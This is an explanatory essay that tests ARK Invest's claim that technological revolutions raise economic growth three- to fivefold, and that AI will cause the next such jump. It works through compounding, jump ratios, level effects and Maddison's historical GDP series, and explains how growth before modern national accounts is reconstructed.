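# Do technological revolutions multiply the economic growth rate? The claim of three-to-fivefold jumps and the historical evidence

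## What does it mean to say that technology made growth jump?

Many investors, journalists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that economic growth has risen in steps. They think that new technology caused each step, that each step made growth several times faster, and that AI will cause another.

In Metatrends' *Big Ideas 2026*, the entrepreneur and investor Peter Diamandis wrote that the world economy grew by about 0.6% a year from 1500 to 1900, and that railways, telephones, electricity and the combustion engine then raised growth to 3%. He was summarising a conversation with Cathie Wood, who runs the American investment firm ARK Invest. In ARK's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, the firm's chief futurist, Brett Winton, forecasts growth of more than 7% a year for the later 2020s. The Economist's *Eureka all day long* (2025) gives a longer series of rising growth rates and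 reports hopes in Silicon Valley of 20–30% a year.

### Output, people and output per head

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Final" means that a loaf of bread is counted but the flour used to make it is not, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation so that different years can be compared. Growth rates below are for real GDP or real GDP per head unless otherwise noted.

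GDP leaves out most unpaid work. In the IMF's *Measuring GDP*, a baker who sells a loaf adds to GDP, but one who bakes the same loaf for the family does not. So GDP rises when households start paying for things they used to do themselves, even if they end up with no more than before. Part of the growth in Winton's forecast comes from this shift, because people would start paying for robots to do the driving and housework they now do unpaid.

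GDP per head is GDP divided by population, and the two growth rates have a simple relation:

(1 + GDP growth) = (1 + population growth) × (1 + growth of GDP per head)

If population grows by 1% and GDP per head by 2%, GDP grows by 3.02%. At rates this low, adding the two is a good approximation.

Whether growth has jumped can depend on whether a writer means total GDP or GDP per head. For most of history, according to an essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, new knowledge about growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people, and living standards hardly changed. In such an economy, GDP can grow faster without anyone getting richer. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) notes that the growth of world output has sped up greatly over 10,000 years, while GDP per head in the frontier economies (those already using the best available technology, which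 cannot grow by copying) has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Someone looking at world GDP and someone looking at American incomes can therefore disagree about whether growth has jumped since the 1870s without either being mistaken.

Output per head can rise because people have more equipment, or because they get more out of the equipment and hours they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the second. It is output relative to the combined quantity of labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and land. For a modern economy, where economists usually fold land into capital, the sum in growth rates is:

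TFP growth = GDP growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

The weights are roughly the shares of national income that go to capital and to labour, here 0.3 and 0.7. If GDP and capital both grow at 3% and labour grows at 1%, TFP grows at 3 − 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.4%. The calculation for a farming economy also needs a large weight for land.

Economists usually measure technical progress by TFP growth, which is the output growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. It therefore also includes the effects of better management, good harvests and errors in the data. It misses some technical progress too, because new technology often arrives inside new machines, and economists then count part of its effect as a contribution from capital.

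### Compounding and doubling time

Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to everything that earlier years added. Output that starts at Y and grows at rate g reaches Y × (1 + g)^t after t years. Setting the multiple equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the growth rate as a decimal, so 3% is 0.03. At 0.6% growth, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.00598, or about 116 years.

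| Growth rate | Doubling time | Output after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | about 116 years | 1.8 |
| 3% | about 23 years | 19 |
| 7% | about 10 years | 868 |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same doubling times and is easier to do in your head. ARK prefers the time output takes to grow tenfold, which replaces ln 2 with ln 10 and is always 3.3 times the doubling time.

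Rearranging the same formula gives the average growth rate over t years, which is the t-th root of the ratio of final to initial output, minus one. This depends only on the first and last values, so the average for 1500 to 1900 would be the same if all the growth had come in the final decades.

### The jump ratio

Here, the jump ratio is the growth rate after a supposed jump divided by the rate before it. If growth rises from 0.6% to 3%, the ratio is five.

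The jump ratio, which is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one, is reasonable to calculate when both rates are well above zero. When the earlier rate is close to zero, the ratio depends almost entirely on how close. Suppose growth rises to 0.5% a year. If it was 0.14% before, the ratio is 3.6, and if it was 0.06%, the ratio is 8.3. Both earlier rates round to 0.1%. Over a century, the difference between them adds up to about 8% of output, and nobody can measure medieval output that closely. If the earlier rate was exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.

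Small starting rates also make small changes look big. A rise in growth from 0.1% to 0.5% a year has a jump ratio of five but adds only 0.4 percentage points, while a rise from 3% to 7% has a ratio of 2.3 and adds four points. The first change is still real, since it cuts the doubling time from about 690 years to about 140, but it is safer to give the points along with the ratio.

### A higher level or a faster rate

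Suppose a new technology makes an economy 30% more productive and takes 30 years to spread. The thirtieth root of 1.3 is 1.0088, so the technology adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth while it spreads. After that, growth goes back to its old rate, but people stay 30% better off than they would have been. Economists call this a level effect.

Suppose the technology raises an economy's growth rate from 2% to 2.9% for 30 years, after which growth returns to 2%. In a second economy, growth also rises from 2% to 2.9% but stays there. Both have identical records through year 30, when output is 2.35 times its starting level, so no data from those years could distinguish them. By year 100, output is 9.4 times its starting level in the first economy and 17.4 times in the second, compared with 7.2 times without the new technology.

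The level effect can also produce a large jump ratio. In an economy that had been growing at 0.2%, the same technology raises growth to about 1.1% for the 30 years, a jump ratio above five.

ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth, And More* (2024) claims that the underlying growth rate "structurally changed for the better" in each period since 1 AD. Yet one of Winton's main examples is a level effect, a one-time rise in output. He supposes that household robots spread from almost no homes to 80% of them in five years, and estimates that this alone could raise growth from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. Once the robots are in the homes, that source of growth ends, unless they also speed up something else.

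Level effects can be very large and can go on for a long time. The economist John Cochrane (2015), in *Smith Meet Jones*, treated China's boom as a pure case: the country removed barriers to efficient production and did not change the pace of invention. GDP per head went up almost eightfold between 2000 and 2014, and was still only 15% of the American figure. (Cochrane's dollar amounts appear to include inflation and exchange-rate changes, so the real rise was smaller.)

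In *Some Thoughts on the Possibility of Changes in Trend Growth*, Charles Jones (2000) used the standard models in which new ideas drive long-run growth to consider what could raise the growth rate permanently. In nearly all of them, one brilliant idea, or even several, raises income but not the long-run growth rate. To raise the rate permanently, a technology has to change how easily people find further ideas, and keep doing so forever. Jones thought information technology might conceivably do this, but also that ideas might get harder to find as people used up the obvious ones. In *The Future of the New Economy*, Jones (2001) wrote that economists could not say what a permanently faster rate would require.

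Jones's 2000 paper contains a further complication, which is that a run of level effects can pass for a steady growth rate. In the standard model of growth through investment, named after the economist Robert Solow, output per worker depends on technology and on the share of income that people invest. A single rise in that share gives a level effect. If the share keeps rising, though, each effect follows on from the last, and:

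growth of output per worker = α/(1 − α) × growth of the investment share + growth of technology

where α is capital's share of income. With α at one third, the multiplier is one half. An investment share that doubled over 70 years, growing at about 1% a year, would add half a point to growth for all of those 70 years, and on a chart this would look like a perfectly stable trend. It has to end, because nobody can invest more than 100% of income. Jones applied the same reasoning to schooling and research, both of which had been expanding for decades, and estimated that about three quarters of American growth after the Second World War came from expansions of this kind. That number depends on the model and on the values he chose for it. If it is anywhere near right, even growth that has looked steady for a century need not be the economy's lasting rate.

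### Four conditions

A step change is a lasting rise from one fairly steady growth rate to another that happens quickly compared with the periods before and after it. The claim that technology made growth jump means that a step change happened and that technology caused it.

Averages make it hard to check whether growth was steady. Suppose an economy grows at 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1800 and at 1.8% from 1800 to 1900, which averages 0.6% over the four centuries. If it then grows at 3%, comparing the averages suggests a fivefold jump in 1900. But growth rose only from 1.8% to 3% in 1900, a ratio of 1.7, and the larger change came in 1800.

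It is also hard to say how fast a change in growth must be to count as a jump. If growth rises slightly every decade for a thousand years, averaging it over separate periods will still show jumps at the boundaries between them. The speed of a change has to be judged against the length of the steady periods on either side. Fifty years of change between two steady periods of five hundred years is quick, but a hundred years of change between two periods of about a hundred years is hardly a jump.

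To count as lasting, faster growth has to continue after the technology has finished spreading. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) estimates that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, so a few decades of faster growth are not enough to rule out a level effect.

Cause is probably the hardest of the four to establish. Growth may have risen because there were more people, more machines or more trade, or because a poor country was copying a rich one. Growth can also lead to new technology, since a larger population has more people who might invent something. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson argued that most new technologies give a one-time gain, and that growth is faster than it was 2,000 years ago because the world puts far more effort into innovation. He counted about 20 million people in research and development today and made a rough guess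 that the effort was about a thousand times smaller then, with a population 30 times smaller and a share of researchers 30 times lower. If he is right about the cause, it is a mistake to credit the rise in growth to the plough, the steam engine or any other single invention, and the question about AI is whether it will add to the world's research effort.

### The four episodes

Most of the technologies that people cite are what economists call general purpose technologies. Niall Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasted a better bread oven, which helps bakers, with steam power, which had uses across the whole economy. General purpose technologies take time to raise productivity because firms have to reorganise around them. Kishtainy cited the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, decades into the Industrial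 Revolution. Anyone who matches a technology to a jump therefore has to say how long a delay they allow between the two.

Four episodes come up again and again:

- Farming began to replace hunting and gathering around 10,000 BC in the Middle East, and later, independently, in several other parts of the world.
- The British Industrial Revolution, usually dated from about 1760 to 1840, brought mechanised spinning, steam engines and factories.
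- Electricity and the internal combustion engine came into use from the 1870s and 1880s and spread through the rich economies over the first half of the twentieth century.
- Computers spread through business from the 1960s, and the internet joined them in the 1990s.

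## Does the three-to-five rule fit the figures used to support it?

The rule comes from Cathie Wood of ARK Invest. In *Why AI Will Spark Exponential Economic Growth*, a TED talk released in December 2023, she said that technology has a history of starting growth off at completely new rates, and that "very often, the jump is between 3 and 5 times" the earlier rate. She gave no past examples in the talk, but forecast that world growth would triple from 2–3% a year to 6–9%.

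The example came later, in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, where Wood called the rise in world growth from 0.6% a year before 1900 to 3% since "a fivefold step up". ARK's forecast of a little over 7% by 2030 would be a further jump of about 2.3 times. Wood called it "maybe a two-and-a-half-fold" step and thought that conservative, but both numbers are below the three-to-fivefold range in the TED talk.

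In September 2026 Wood repeated the figures on CNBC. According to Asianet Newsable, Wood expected growth above 7%, perhaps on average, "during the next three to five years". The "three to five" here refers to years, not to the growth multiple.

The date of the step is also a little odd. Wood credits the step partly to railways, but Brett Winton says in ARK Invest's companion video that railways already made up more than 60% of the stock market's value in the late 1800s. Investors had therefore paid for much of the railway network during the period when, according to Wood, growth was 0.6%.

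### ARK's longer series

ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth* (2024), a newsletter, splits the past 2,000 years more finely. For each period it gives the number of years that output would need to grow tenfold. If that number is T, then:

growth rate = 10^(1/T) − 1

For instance, T = 720 gives a growth rate of 0.32% a year. The table shows all of ARK's figures converted this way, with jump ratios calculated from the unrounded rates.

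| Period and ARK's main technologies | Years to grow tenfold | Growth rate | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thousand years AD: waterwheel, concrete | 16,500 | 0.014% | – |
| To 1500: heavy plough | 1,600 | 0.14% | 10.3 |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution: steam engine | 720 | 0.32% | 2.2 |
| Second industrial revolution: combustion engine, telephone, electricity, railways | 150 | 1.5% | 4.8 |
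| Since the mid-twentieth century: chips, personal computers, internet | 65 | 3.6% | 2.3 |
| Forecast to 2030 | about 30 | about 8% | 2.2 |

Only one of the four historical ratios is between three and five. The forecast is also outside that range, and if growth reached 7% instead of 8%, the last ratio would be 1.9.

The ratio of 10.3 is close to meaningless because the earlier growth rate is so near zero. ARK drew partly on a database that continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) put world output at about $103 billion in AD 1 and $117 billion in AD 1000, in 1990 prices, and warned that the figures before 1820 involve more conjecture than later ones. These figures give a jump ratio of about 12 at AD 1000. The ratio would be about 6 if the AD 1000 estimate were 10% higher, and about 70 if it were 10% lower.

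ARK very probably measured growth from 1500 to 1820 and from 1820 to 1950. At the growth rates in Maddison's tables for those periods, output would take about 715 and 147 years to multiply by ten, close to ARK's 720 and 150. If ARK did use those years, it credits the steam engine with growth from 1500 to 1820, before the productivity gains that Crafts dates to after 1830. It also credits telephones and electricity with growth over a period that began half a century before either came into use.

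ARK's forecast of about 30 years rests partly on a chart of these tenfold times. Its horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the number of years left until 2050, a scale ARK tuned to best fit the historical data. Dates on this axis get further apart as 2050 approaches. The decade from 2020 to 2030 takes up as much room as the 183 years from 1500 to 1683, because the time left until 2050 shrinks by a third in both cases. A straight line through the points therefore drops as far in that decade as over those 183 years. With 2100 as the end date, the same decade would take up only as much room as the 75 years after 1500.

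ARK acknowledges in its newsletter that the axis scaling "is doing a lot of the work" and that slight changes could move the date of the acceleration. It says it is still comfortable with the forecast because its separate estimates for robots and robotaxis come to almost the same total. The chart also fits poorly with a theory that growth rises in steps, since a straight line on it represents growth that accelerates continuously.

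### The Economist's series

The Economist's 2025 article on AI and growth opens with world growth rates, which Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes in full. Growth was 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth. The rate therefore rose by factors of 5, 3.8 and 1.5. The first two fit Wood's rule, which makes this the best support for it among the published series, but neither holds up well.

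The ratio of five depends on rounding the pre-1700 growth rate to 0.1%. The Economist says output takes nearly a millennium to double at the pre-1700 rate, but at exactly 0.1% it would take 693 years. The unrounded rate must be nearer 0.075%, which is about what Maddison's tables give for AD 1 to 1700. Starting from 0.075%, growth rose nearly sevenfold.

Whether the rule fits also depends on how far back the comparison goes. In Maddison's tables, output grew by 0.52% a year from 1700 to 1820. That is 6.9 times the average growth rate of the previous seventeen centuries and 2.6 times that of the previous two. It is 4.6 times the rate of the seventeenth century alone, a poor century in which China's population fell from 160 million to 138 million.

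The Economist links the rise after 1700 to spinning jennies and steam engines, which is hard to reconcile with where the growth happened. In Maddison's figures, China accounts for the largest share of the increase in world output between 1700 and 1820, about 45%, and Britain for about 8%. China's growth came from a larger population of farmers, who had no steam engines. Its population rose from 138 million to 381 million over those years, while its output per head did not change.

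The 3.8-fold jump compares average growth for 1700–1820 with a rate at the end of the nineteenth century and skips the years between. Maddison puts growth at 0.93% for 1820–70. Including that period splits the jump into two smaller rises, of about 1.8-fold and twofold.

### Three industrial revolutions in a climate model

Economists have used jump ratios too. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In one of their two scenarios AI has the force of an industrial revolution, and they had to decide how much faster that would make the economy grow. They took the answer from history:

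- For the first industrial revolution they used a ratio of 2.5, from an estimate by Bouscasse and colleagues that productivity growth in England rose from about 2% to 5% per decade.
- For the second, which they date to about 1870–1914, they compared growth rates of world GDP per head from Maddison's 2010 data. The rate rose from 0.54% to 1.20%, which they give as a ratio of 2.24.
- For the digital revolution after 1970 they did the same, and found a rise from 1.20% to 2.50%, a ratio of 2.08.

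In the model, GDP per head then grows at 4.1% a year in 2100, against 1.8% without AI. The three directly calculated ratios are therefore all between two and two and a half, below the bottom of Wood's range.

The last ratio is probably much too high. Ye and colleagues date the digital revolution only as "post-1970" and do not say when their 2.50% average ends. In Maddison's 2003 tables, world GDP per head grew by 1.41% a year from 1973 to 2001. Even from 1950 to 2001, which includes the post-war boom, growth averaged only 2.1%. For growth to average 2.5% from 1970 to 2008, when Maddison's 2010 data end, GDP per head would have had to grow by nearly 7% a year after 2001, and it grew far more slowly than that. The 2.50% may come from a short run of good years.

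Using 1.41% instead lowers the digital ratio to about 1.2 and the average of the three ratios from 2.3 to 2.0. That would reduce the growth rate in the scenario by perhaps half a percentage point.

### How the choice of periods makes the ratios

All these series depend heavily on Maddison's work, and yet they give different jumps. The main reason is that each writer cuts the past into different periods. Maddison's own division has six of them between 1500 and 2001:

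| Period | GDP growth | Population growth | Growth of GDP per head | Jump ratio, GDP | Jump ratio, GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.05% | – | – |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 0.40% | 0.54% | 2.9 | about 11 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 0.80% | 1.30% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 0.93% | 0.88% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 1.93% | 2.92% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 1.62% | 1.41% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

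None of the GDP ratios is between three and five, though one comes close at 2.9. Two are below one, which means growth slowed.

Merging the first three periods into one and the last three into another produces ARK's single fivefold step. The tables have no world total for 1900, but 1913 is close enough. Output grew by 0.58% a year from 1500 to 1913 and by 3.0% a year from 1913 to 2001, a ratio of 5.2. These figures nearly match Wood's, so the arithmetic behind *Big Ideas 2026* is sound.

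The world economy hardly ever grew at 0.6%. It grew at about half that rate for 320 years, then at 0.93%, and then at 2.11% in the 43 years before 1913. Those 43 years are a tenth of the merged period but account for well over a third of its growth (measured in logarithms, so that each doubling counts the same). Growth was already above 2% before Wood's step, and it was lower in the decades just after.

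Growth averaged 3.0% from 1913 to 1973 and 3.05% from 1973 to 2001, so 3% is a reasonable summary of the twentieth century. The years 1913–1973 can fairly be treated as one period because two world wars and the Depression held back growth until 1950, and the boom afterwards was partly a recovery. The rate to compare with 3% is then the 2.11% of 1870–1913, which gives a jump ratio of 1.4.

Almost any other date would also have produced a big jump. The next table shows the same data split in two at each of five dates.

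| Date of the cut | Growth from 1500 to the cut | Growth from the cut to 2001 | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.32% | 2.22% | 6.9 |
| 1870 | 0.41% | 2.72% | 6.7 |
| 1913 | 0.58% | 3.01% | 5.2 |
| 1950 | 0.68% | 3.88% | 5.7 |
| 1973 | 0.88% | 3.05% | 3.5 |

The most telling case is the bottom row, where world growth fell by more than a third in 1973, from 4.90% to 3.05%. Yet average growth since 1973 is still 3.5 times the average from 1500 to 1973, so someone could credit the microprocessor with a jump within Wood's range. The slow early centuries pull the earlier average down so far that even a slowdown looks like a jump. Comparing longer periods gives even larger ratios. The economist Robin Hanson, who goes back to the hunter-gatherers, finds jumps of around a hundredfold.

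Splitting the period from 1500 to 1998 at 1820 and 1950 gives yet another answer. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, which published an earlier version of Maddison's estimates, growth is 0.3% from 1500 to 1820, 1.6% from 1820 to 1950 and 3.9% from 1950 to 1998, so the ratios are about 5 and 2.4. These figures are essentially the later part of ARK's 2024 series. The fivefold jump comes in 1820 here but in 1900 in ARK's 2026 series, so the two cannot be the same jump.

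The 1973 slowdown is another problem for ARK. The 2024 newsletter attributes the 3.6% growth since the middle of the last century to chips, personal computers and the internet. But growth in that period was fastest before 1973, when nobody had a personal computer or the internet. Much of it was catch-up growth, with output rising by 9.3% a year in Japan and 4.8% in Western Europe from 1950 to 1973, against 3.9% in the United States. ARK also says that mainstream forecasters, who expect growth below 3.6%, are predicting "a rendition of the dark ages". Growth has already slowed once in the computer age by more than those forecasts require, without causing anything like a dark age.

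World output did grow nearly ten times as fast in 1973–2001 as in 1500–1820, and no plausible error in the early figures would remove a change of that size. But the acceleration took a century and a half or more, and the number and size of the jumps depend on where a writer puts the boundaries between periods.

### Population and income per head

Wood's comparison is about total GDP, and much of the 3% came from there being more people. Splitting the two merged periods gives:

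| | 1500–1913 | 1913–2001 | Rise in percentage points | Jump ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.58% | 3.01% | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Population | 0.34% | 1.41% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GDP per head | 0.24% | 1.58% | 1.3 | 6.6 |

Population growth accounts for a little under half of both the 3% and the rise. The OECD summary of Maddison's work shows the same split over a slightly different period, with world income per head rising more than eightfold and population more than fivefold between 1820 and 1998.

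The jump ratio for GDP per head is 6.6, which is above Wood's range. It is larger than the ratio for GDP, even though the rise in percentage points is only about half as big, again because the starting rate is small. It also has the same problem of merging periods. In Maddison's six periods, growth of GDP per head rose about elevenfold after 1820, from almost nothing, and then 2.4-fold after 1870. After that it fell, more than tripled, and halved.

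Population matters most in a comparison of the railway age with the computer age. World GDP grew by 2.11% a year in 1870–1913 and by 3.05% in 1973–2001. Population growth rose from 0.80% to 1.62% a year between the two periods, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the difference. Output per head grew only slightly faster in the later period, at 1.41% a year compared with 1.30%.

Better medicine, sanitation and fertiliser kept alive hundreds of millions of people who would otherwise have died young, so leaving out population growth understates what technology did. That is a fair reason to look at total GDP when judging the past, but it does little to justify carrying the 3% forward, because birth rates have since fallen and world population now grows by a little under 1% a year.

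Slower population growth makes ARK's forecast more demanding than it looks. With population growing at 0.9% a year, GDP growth of 7% requires output per head to grow by about 6%. Output per head grew by an average of 1.6% a year in 1913–2001, so its growth rate would have to be multiplied by 3.8, well above the factor of two and a half that Wood described as conservative.

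## How are growth rates estimated for centuries without national accounts?

Statistical offices in western Europe and North America began to publish regular national accounts only during or soon after the Second World War. Historians later estimated nearly every earlier figure from records kept for other purposes, such as customs books, tax rolls and parish registers. Our World in Data (2025) warns that no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, or before 1950 in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. The growth rates for 1500–1820 and 1820–1870 in the tables above are therefore reconstructions, and parts of them are much more reliable than others.

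One can measure GDP by adding up what everyone produces (after subtracting the inputs they buy), what everyone earns, or what everyone spends on final goods. In principle, all three give the same total. For the centuries before 1870, historians mostly use output and sometimes income.

### Counting what people produced

England has some of the best medieval records. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues estimated output for every year from 1270 to 1870 (Broadberry 2020, *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*). Their figures cover England alone until 1700 and all of Great Britain after that.

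Crop output was calculated by multiplying the acreage of each crop by its yield per acre. The earliest yields come from the accounts of medieval manors, later ones from probate inventories (lists of the goods that farmers left when they died), and those from 1720 onwards from farmers' own account books. Output from animals was calculated in the same way. For wool, the number of sheep was multiplied by the share that gave wool and by the amount of wool from each. Prices were then used to add wheat, wool and everything else together.

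Estimating industrial output takes more ingenuity. Customs officers kept detailed records of wool and cloth exports. For iron, one historian reconstructed a list of every blast furnace with its capacity and working years, and for tin there are receipts from a duty on the metal. The team estimated building work partly from cathedrals, and book production from the number of titles in the British Library. For services, they measured government by its revenue and shipping by tonnage and distance. They assumed that housing and domestic service grew at the same rate as population, so these two contribute nothing to estimated growth per head.

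To combine the sectors, they weighted the growth of each by its share of total output. Suppose farming is 50% of the economy and grows by 10%, industry is 30% and grows by 30%, and services are 20% and grow by 10%. Total output grows by 5 + 9 + 2 = 16%. If industry and farming were 40% each, growth would be 18%. Because the shares affect the result, economic historians have argued for decades over the weight of industry in the British figures.

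The last step is to divide by population. Estimates based on parish registers go back to 1541. For earlier years the team worked from the number of tenants on a sample of manors.

Few countries have records that allow all this, and an output estimate can rest on much less evidence than the English one. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* (Van Zanden and Bolt, 2021) examines a Chinese series running from 980 to 1850. Grain makes up almost three quarters of estimated GDP in the base year. The series uses population as a proxy for output in textiles, most other manufacturing, building and housing. It omits silk, tea and printing, and its weights never change. Such a series could hardly show a burst of growth in anything except farming.

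### Adding up what people earned

The second method adds up wages, rents and the returns on capital. Records of rents and returns are scarce, so many historians have tracked only real wages, which are wages adjusted for the prices of what workers bought.

Most surviving wage records give daily pay, but yearly income also depends on how many days people worked. If the daily wage stays the same and people go from working 250 days a year to 300, their yearly income rises by 20% while the wage series stays flat. The economic historian Gregory Clark assumed a constant working year and estimated little long-run growth in England between 1250 and 1850. Broadberry and colleagues estimated output instead and found considerable growth. They attribute the difference mainly to a slow lengthening of the working year after the Black Death.

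Clark objected that there was hardly any direct evidence that people had started working longer. Later research found some by comparing daily wages with the pay of workers on yearly contracts, which shows how many days' pay a year's work was worth. This evidence makes the output series the better guide, but it does not settle exactly how much longer people worked.

### Estimating from food and towns

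For countries with few output records, historians use a short cut. It starts from the food that people must have eaten:

farm output = r × c × N

Here c is food consumption per head, N is population, and r is the ratio of food production to consumption, which is 1 if the country neither imports nor exports food. Nobody recorded c, so historians estimate it from prices and incomes:

ln c = constant − 0.6 × ln(price of food) + 0.1 × ln(price of other goods) + 0.5 × ln(income)

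Both prices are relative to prices in general. The numbers, which have to add up to zero, are the ones the economic historian Robert Allen used for early modern Europe. They mean, for instance, that a 10% rise in income raises food consumption by about 5%. Historians generally use real wages to measure income.

The rest of the economy comes from the share of people living in towns:

total output = farm output / (1 − non-farm share)

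with the town share standing in for the non-farm share. If food consumption per head stays the same and the town share rises from 10% to 20%, output per head rises from 1.11 times farm output to 1.25 times, or by 12.5%.

The share of people living in towns can be a misleading guide to how many farmed, because many people in the countryside did other work. In 1550 only 3.5% of the English lived in towns, which would suggest that 70–80% worked in farming and similar occupations. But men's wills often state their occupation, and Clark found from them that the figure was only about 60% in 1570.

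Historians have used both methods on England, so the short cut can be tested there. According to van Zanden and Bolt, GDP per head rose by about 50% between 1250 and 1820 by the short cut and by 150% when historians counted output. Those are growth rates of 0.07% and 0.16% a year. Growth after 1820 is the same in both cases, so the short cut gives a jump in the growth rate more than twice as large.

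Van Zanden and Bolt think the shortcut generally understates early growth, because it uses only three to five historical series, leaves out new products and assumes that tastes never change. That would make later jumps look too big in most of Europe. For China between 1738 and 1850, however, another team found that wages and output gave fairly similar results.

### Where no records survive

For most of the world before 1820, historians also lack usable data on wages and on the share of people living in towns. They instead multiply estimated population by an assumed income per person, usually not far above subsistence.

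Angus Maddison, whose figures underlie almost every series in the previous section, set this minimum at $400 a year in 1990 international dollars, each of which buys what one dollar bought in the United States in 1990. Of the 27 incomes he gave for countries and regions in AD 1000, 26 are between $400 and $450. He often assumed a growth rate to fill the centuries between an assumed figure and a better one. In his estimates, income per head grows at the same 0.170% a year from 1500 to 1820 in Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland.

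The economist Brad DeLong used another method, published by Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, to estimate incomes before 1820 from population growth. Before the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per head was higher. DeLong fitted a line to that relation and used it to calculate the earlier incomes. This method assumes that population growth depended on how far people were above subsistence, so its results cannot be evidence for that assumption.

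### The Maddison Project Database

Colleagues of Maddison set up the Maddison Project in 2010 to continue his work. The University of Groningen hosts its database and lists four releases, from 2013, 2018, 2020 and 2023. The latest, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. Its income estimates for 13 countries go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution, according to the University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* (2024).

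The database compares countries by their incomes in 1990 and then works backwards:

income in 1820 = income in 1990 / growth multiple from 1820 to 1990

Any change to the estimate of recent growth therefore also changes estimates for the distant past. When new research lowered estimates of China's growth since 1952, for example, its estimated income in the 1950s rose. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2024) tested newer price comparisons as a starting point but kept those from 1990. They added 2011 prices for recent decades and a comparison of Britain and the United States in 1909.

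Most of this work covers single countries, and totals for world regions begin only in 1820. The usual chart of world output, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026), uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward. For earlier years it uses growth rates, taken from the Maddison Project for 1820 to 1990 and from Maddison's last database, of 2010, for everything before that. Our World in Data updated the chart in July 2026, but its estimates for the first eighteen centuries include no research done since 2010.

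The chart also has very few dates before the twentieth century: 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1850, 1870 and 1900. It has no estimates in between, so it assumes steady growth from each date to the next, and a jump can appear only at one of these dates. Suppose growth rose from 0.3% to 0.9% in 1760. The average for 1700–1820 would be 0.6%, so the chart would show growth doubling in 1700 and rising by half in 1820, instead of tripling in 1760.

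Historians have also used assumptions to fill gaps in some country series. Bolt and van Zanden (2013), in *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, assumed that Brazil had no growth per head from 1800 to 1850, and that Argentina grew as fast from 1870 to 1884 as it did from 1884 to 1890.

The world figures for 1, 1000, 1500 and 1820 differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

- **AD 1.** For the Roman Empire, Bolt and van Zanden adopted an average income of about $700, with a range of $600 to $800, and rejected another estimate of up to $1,000. They set incomes in the provinces by rule: $800 in Italy, $700 in the east and $600 in newer conquests such as Gaul. That is a reasonable guess about a well-documented empire. Most of the rest of the world has no comparable evidence.
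- **1000.** Maddison's incomes are nearly all assumptions. Broadberry puts China at around $1,000 a head, which is more than double Maddison's figure.
- **1500.** Maddison gave western Europe $771 a head. The newer country studies suggest $1,200 or more, and even Spain, the poorest of the six countries with estimates, was above $771.
- **1820.** Bolt and van Zanden, in a later chapter for the OECD, graded the data from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (a range of proxies). Western Europe, East Asia and the group that includes the United States get a 3 for 1820. Every other region gets a 4.

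1950 is the first year in which every region has grade 1. That grade does not guarantee accuracy, since Bolt and van Zanden describe the figures for sub-Saharan Africa after 1950 as comparatively weak.

### The case against the early figures

The harshest critic is Clark, whose *A. Maddison* reviews the 2007 book *Contours of the World Economy 1–2030 AD*. Clark called the numbers for years before 1820 "fictions" and mainly criticized the $400 minimum.

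Clark calculates that $400 a year would buy about 1,500 calories of bread a day and nothing else. Modern hunter-gatherers and shifting farmers eat a median of 2,340 calories, some of it meat. Skeletons are also evidence that the figure is too low. English men in 1820, with an income of about $1,900 on Maddison's scale, averaged about 168 cm in height, while the median for societies in AD 1000 and earlier is 166 cm. People with a fifth of the income should have been much shorter. Wages are further evidence against the figure. At an income of $400, an unskilled day's work would pay for about 1.5 kg of bread, but English farm labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kg a day in 1209 and 9 kg in the 1440s.

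If the true minimum was $700, Clark noted, the world had no growth in income per head between AD 1 and 1820. In Maddison's figures, as the OECD summarises them, world population rose fourfold between 1000 and 1820 and income per head rose by about 50%, so output rose sixfold, or by 0.22% a year. Without the rise in income per head, output would have grown by 0.17% a year. The jump ratio at 1820 would then rise from about 4.3 to 5.5 for total GDP, and would be undefined for GDP per head because the earlier growth rate would be zero.

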